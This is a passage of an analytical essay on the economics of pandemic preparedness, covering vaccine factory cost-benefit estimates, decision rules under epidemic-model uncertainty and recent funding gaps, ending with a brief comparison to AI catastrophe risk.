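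The size of the French order is easier to defend than it looks. When the government placed it, experts expected each person to need two doses, though one later proved enough for most people. The pandemic also killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year, and Summers notes in *Using the lessons of economics to stop global pandemics before they start* that tourism in Mexico fell by 43 percent. The weaker part of the decision was committing to so many doses without a cheap way to cancel them.

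Governments had good reason to fear a pandemic when they bought Tamiflu, but they spent a lot of money without knowing how much the drug would help. Its manufacturer had not yet released the full results of its trials. In 2014 Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day and found no reliable evidence that it kept people out of hospital. Other researchers found fewer deaths among hospital patients who took it, but those patients had not been randomly assigned to treatment.

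### Before Covid-19

Experts warned repeatedly of a pandemic in the years before Covid-19. Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, pointed out that the SARS outbreak of 2003 had cost the world economy $30 billion in four months. In 2016 an international commission recommended spending an extra $4.5 billion a year on preparedness. In September 2019 a board set up by the World Bank and the World Health Organization warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people.

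Little money followed, with less than 1 percent of international health aid going to pandemic preparedness in 2019. Governments and foundations set up the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) in 2017 to develop vaccines. The World Bank also sold pandemic bonds, but these could pay out only after a disease had spread.

*Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) cites estimates that Covid-19 reduced world output by $13.8 trillion and caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths. Drug companies developed vaccines at record speed, yet it took about two years from the discovery of the virus to make enough for 70 percent of the world's population. Most of that delay came from expanding production after regulators approved the vaccines.

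The low spending was a mistake even without hindsight. If a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, spending $4.5 billion a year is worthwhile if it reduces the damage from such a pandemic by $450 billion, about 3 percent of the output lost to Covid-19. But most decades would pass without such a pandemic, and voters would then have had no reason to complain about a government that saved the money.

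### What spare vaccine factories are worth

Glennerster and colleagues propose building vaccine factories before the next pandemic. Their program would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year after that. It would produce enough vaccine for 70 percent of the world's people within six months.

To estimate how often pandemics happen, they use a record of 476 epidemics since 1600. The long record shows how much rarer severe epidemics are than mild ones, and the past 20 years show how often epidemics of any size now occur. In a given year, the chance of an epidemic that kills at least *i* of every 1,000 people is approximately

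0.133 × (1 + 125*i*)<sup>−0.71</sup>.

For Covid-19, the paper uses an *i* of 0.32, which corresponds to roughly 7.5 million deaths over three years and gives a pandemic that bad about a 1 percent chance each year. If the true number of deaths was 21 million, as one of the paper's tables has it, *i* would be about 0.9 and a pandemic that bad would come only about once in 220 years.

With an exponent below 1, the tail is so fat that the expected number of deaths would be infinite without a limit on how many people an epidemic could kill. Glennerster and colleagues set that limit far below the whole population, basing it on the highest estimate for the 1918 flu. With this limit, they estimate the expected loss from pandemics at $712 billion a year, nearly three quarters of it from deaths.

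They compare the program with waiting for a pandemic and then building factories as fast as possible. Building early lets the world reach the 70 percent target about seven months sooner in the next serious pandemic. In present value, this is worth $539 billion and costs an extra $35 billion, for a net gain of $504 billion. The gain changes with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Net gain over waiting, in billions |
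|---|---|
| Baseline | $504 |
| Vaccines can prevent 30% of the remaining harm instead of 50% | $288 |
| Epidemics are half as likely | $293 |
| Future costs and benefits count for 6% less each year instead of 4% | $328 |
| They count for 2% less each year | $1,045 |
| An epidemic can kill any number of people | $1,255 |

The estimate depends most on how bad the worst pandemics could be, which is also the hardest thing to learn from history. But that affects only the size of the gain. Waiting would be the better choice only if epidemics were 20 times rarer than in the baseline, or if vaccines prevented only 3 percent of the remaining harm. The table changes one assumption at a time, but even its three pessimistic assumptions combined would leave a gain of roughly $100 billion.

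Building early is better under every assumption in the table, so it is the better choice by expected value, maxmin and minimax regret. A government can therefore choose between these two options without settling which decision rule is right.

The calculation probably underestimates how hard upkeep is. Reserve factories have to work when needed, and during Covid-19 one American company with a reserve contract contaminated its vaccine. Governments would also have to keep paying $5 billion a year through decades without a pandemic. Companies have little reason to fund the capacity themselves. They sold Covid-19 vaccines for $6 to $40, while the capacity to produce one more course a year was worth about $5,800 to society in early 2021.

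Factories in one country leave more vaccine for the rest, so countries may hope that others will pay. But the United States would gain an estimated $61 billion by running a program for its own population, so it has reason to pay even if others don't.

### Choosing between epidemic models

Governments face a different kind of uncertainty once a pandemic starts. In March 2020 a team at Imperial College London compared mitigation, which would slow the spread of Covid-19 and protect the people most at risk, with suppression, which would aim to cut cases to a low level and keep them there. The team recommended suppression, and Britain and the United States soon moved toward it.

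Manski (2020), in *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, objects that the team considered the effects on hospitals but not on the economy, and assumed how many households would obey the rules. Even basic facts were unclear at the time. Using only assumptions he found credible, Manski and a colleague could conclude only that between 0.4 and 52.5 percent of people in Illinois had been infected by April 24.

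*Uncertainty and decision-making during a crisis* (a working paper by Berger, Berger and colleagues that became "Rational policymaking during a pandemic", 2021) recommends using decision theory, even informally, to make decisions under uncertainty in a crisis. Berger and colleagues think this would make decisions more responsible and transparent. Chicago Booth's *How to Make Rational, Transparent Pandemic Policy* warns that leaders may find one model that supports what they already want to do and trust it too much.

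An invented example shows how the choice of rule can matter. Suppose there are two epidemic models, and the total harm to health and the economy, as a percentage of a year's income, is:

| | Severe model | Mild model | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| Suppression | 14 | 12 | 8 |

Suppression is the better choice under maxmin because its worst result is 14, compared with 20 for mitigation. Mitigation is better under minimax regret. Suppression has the better expected value only if the severe model has a probability above 57 percent. People who accept both models can therefore still disagree about what to do, so a leader who says the government is "following the science" has left out part of the explanation.

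Manski suggests "adaptive diversification," in which different places try different policies and governments shift toward whatever works. He does not use minimax regret to calculate a Covid-19 policy, and in August 2020 he knew of no study that had used formal decision theory to choose one. In the example, having 43 percent of places choose suppression minimizes the largest regret, at about 3.4. Dividing the country also produces evidence about which policy works better, which a uniform policy cannot provide. The arithmetic assumes that each place's results depend only on its own policy, but infected people can spread the disease to other places.

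### What governments are paying now

In May 2025 the World Health Organization's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement. It cannot take effect until they settle how to share samples of dangerous viruses and bacteria, and the vaccines that result. *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic ‘Biodefence’, Industry And Health Leaders Urge* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that the talks were still stuck in October 2026, while health and aid budgets were shrinking.

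That month the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on preparedness by 153 votes to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina against. The declaration cites an estimated shortfall of $15 billion a year (Cullinan, 2026, *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*). A group of charities and campaigners complained that it contains few measurable commitments.

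Recent payments are much smaller. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, awarded $499.6 million to 20 projects in February 2026, according to *The Crisis That Didn't Happen* (Fletcher, 2026). In September, Norway and Britain promised CEPI up to $240 million for its 2027–2031 plan, or about $48 million a year (CEPI, 2026). Together, the grants and one year of these pledges come to less than 4 percent of the yearly shortfall. These figures leave out what countries spend on their own laboratories and hospitals.

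If the expected loss from pandemics is $712 billion a year, spending another $15 billion would be worthwhile if it reduced that loss by a little over 2 percent. Governments have not provided the money, even though Covid-19 is recent, the danger is familiar and most of them agree they are unprepared. This suggests that better estimates of the danger from AI would not be enough to persuade governments to spend.

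### How far the comparison with AI goes

Researchers can estimate how often pandemics happen because epidemics are common, and the small ones help to show how likely the large ones are. Glennerster and colleagues used 20 years of data, and seven of those years had at least one epidemic large enough to count. Researchers have no such record from which to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe.

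The effect of spending is also much clearer for vaccines than for AI safety research. Doubling the number of factories can roughly double the speed of production, and trials show whether a vaccine works. Tamiflu may be the closer comparison, because governments bought it without being able to check how well it worked, while the seller held much of the evidence. AI companies likewise know more than governments do about how well their safety methods work.

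Unlike extinction, pandemics also leave survivors who can do better next time. The 1976 program led to better monitoring of vaccine side effects, and Covid-19 showed how quickly companies could develop a vaccine. But people do not always use what they learn. When demand for Covid-19 shots fell, manufacturers began closing vaccine production lines.

Spare vaccine factories could also help against a virus designed with AI, but Glennerster and colleagues assume that vaccines would be ready for 70 percent of people in six months. An engineered virus might spread worldwide before then, or resist the vaccine.
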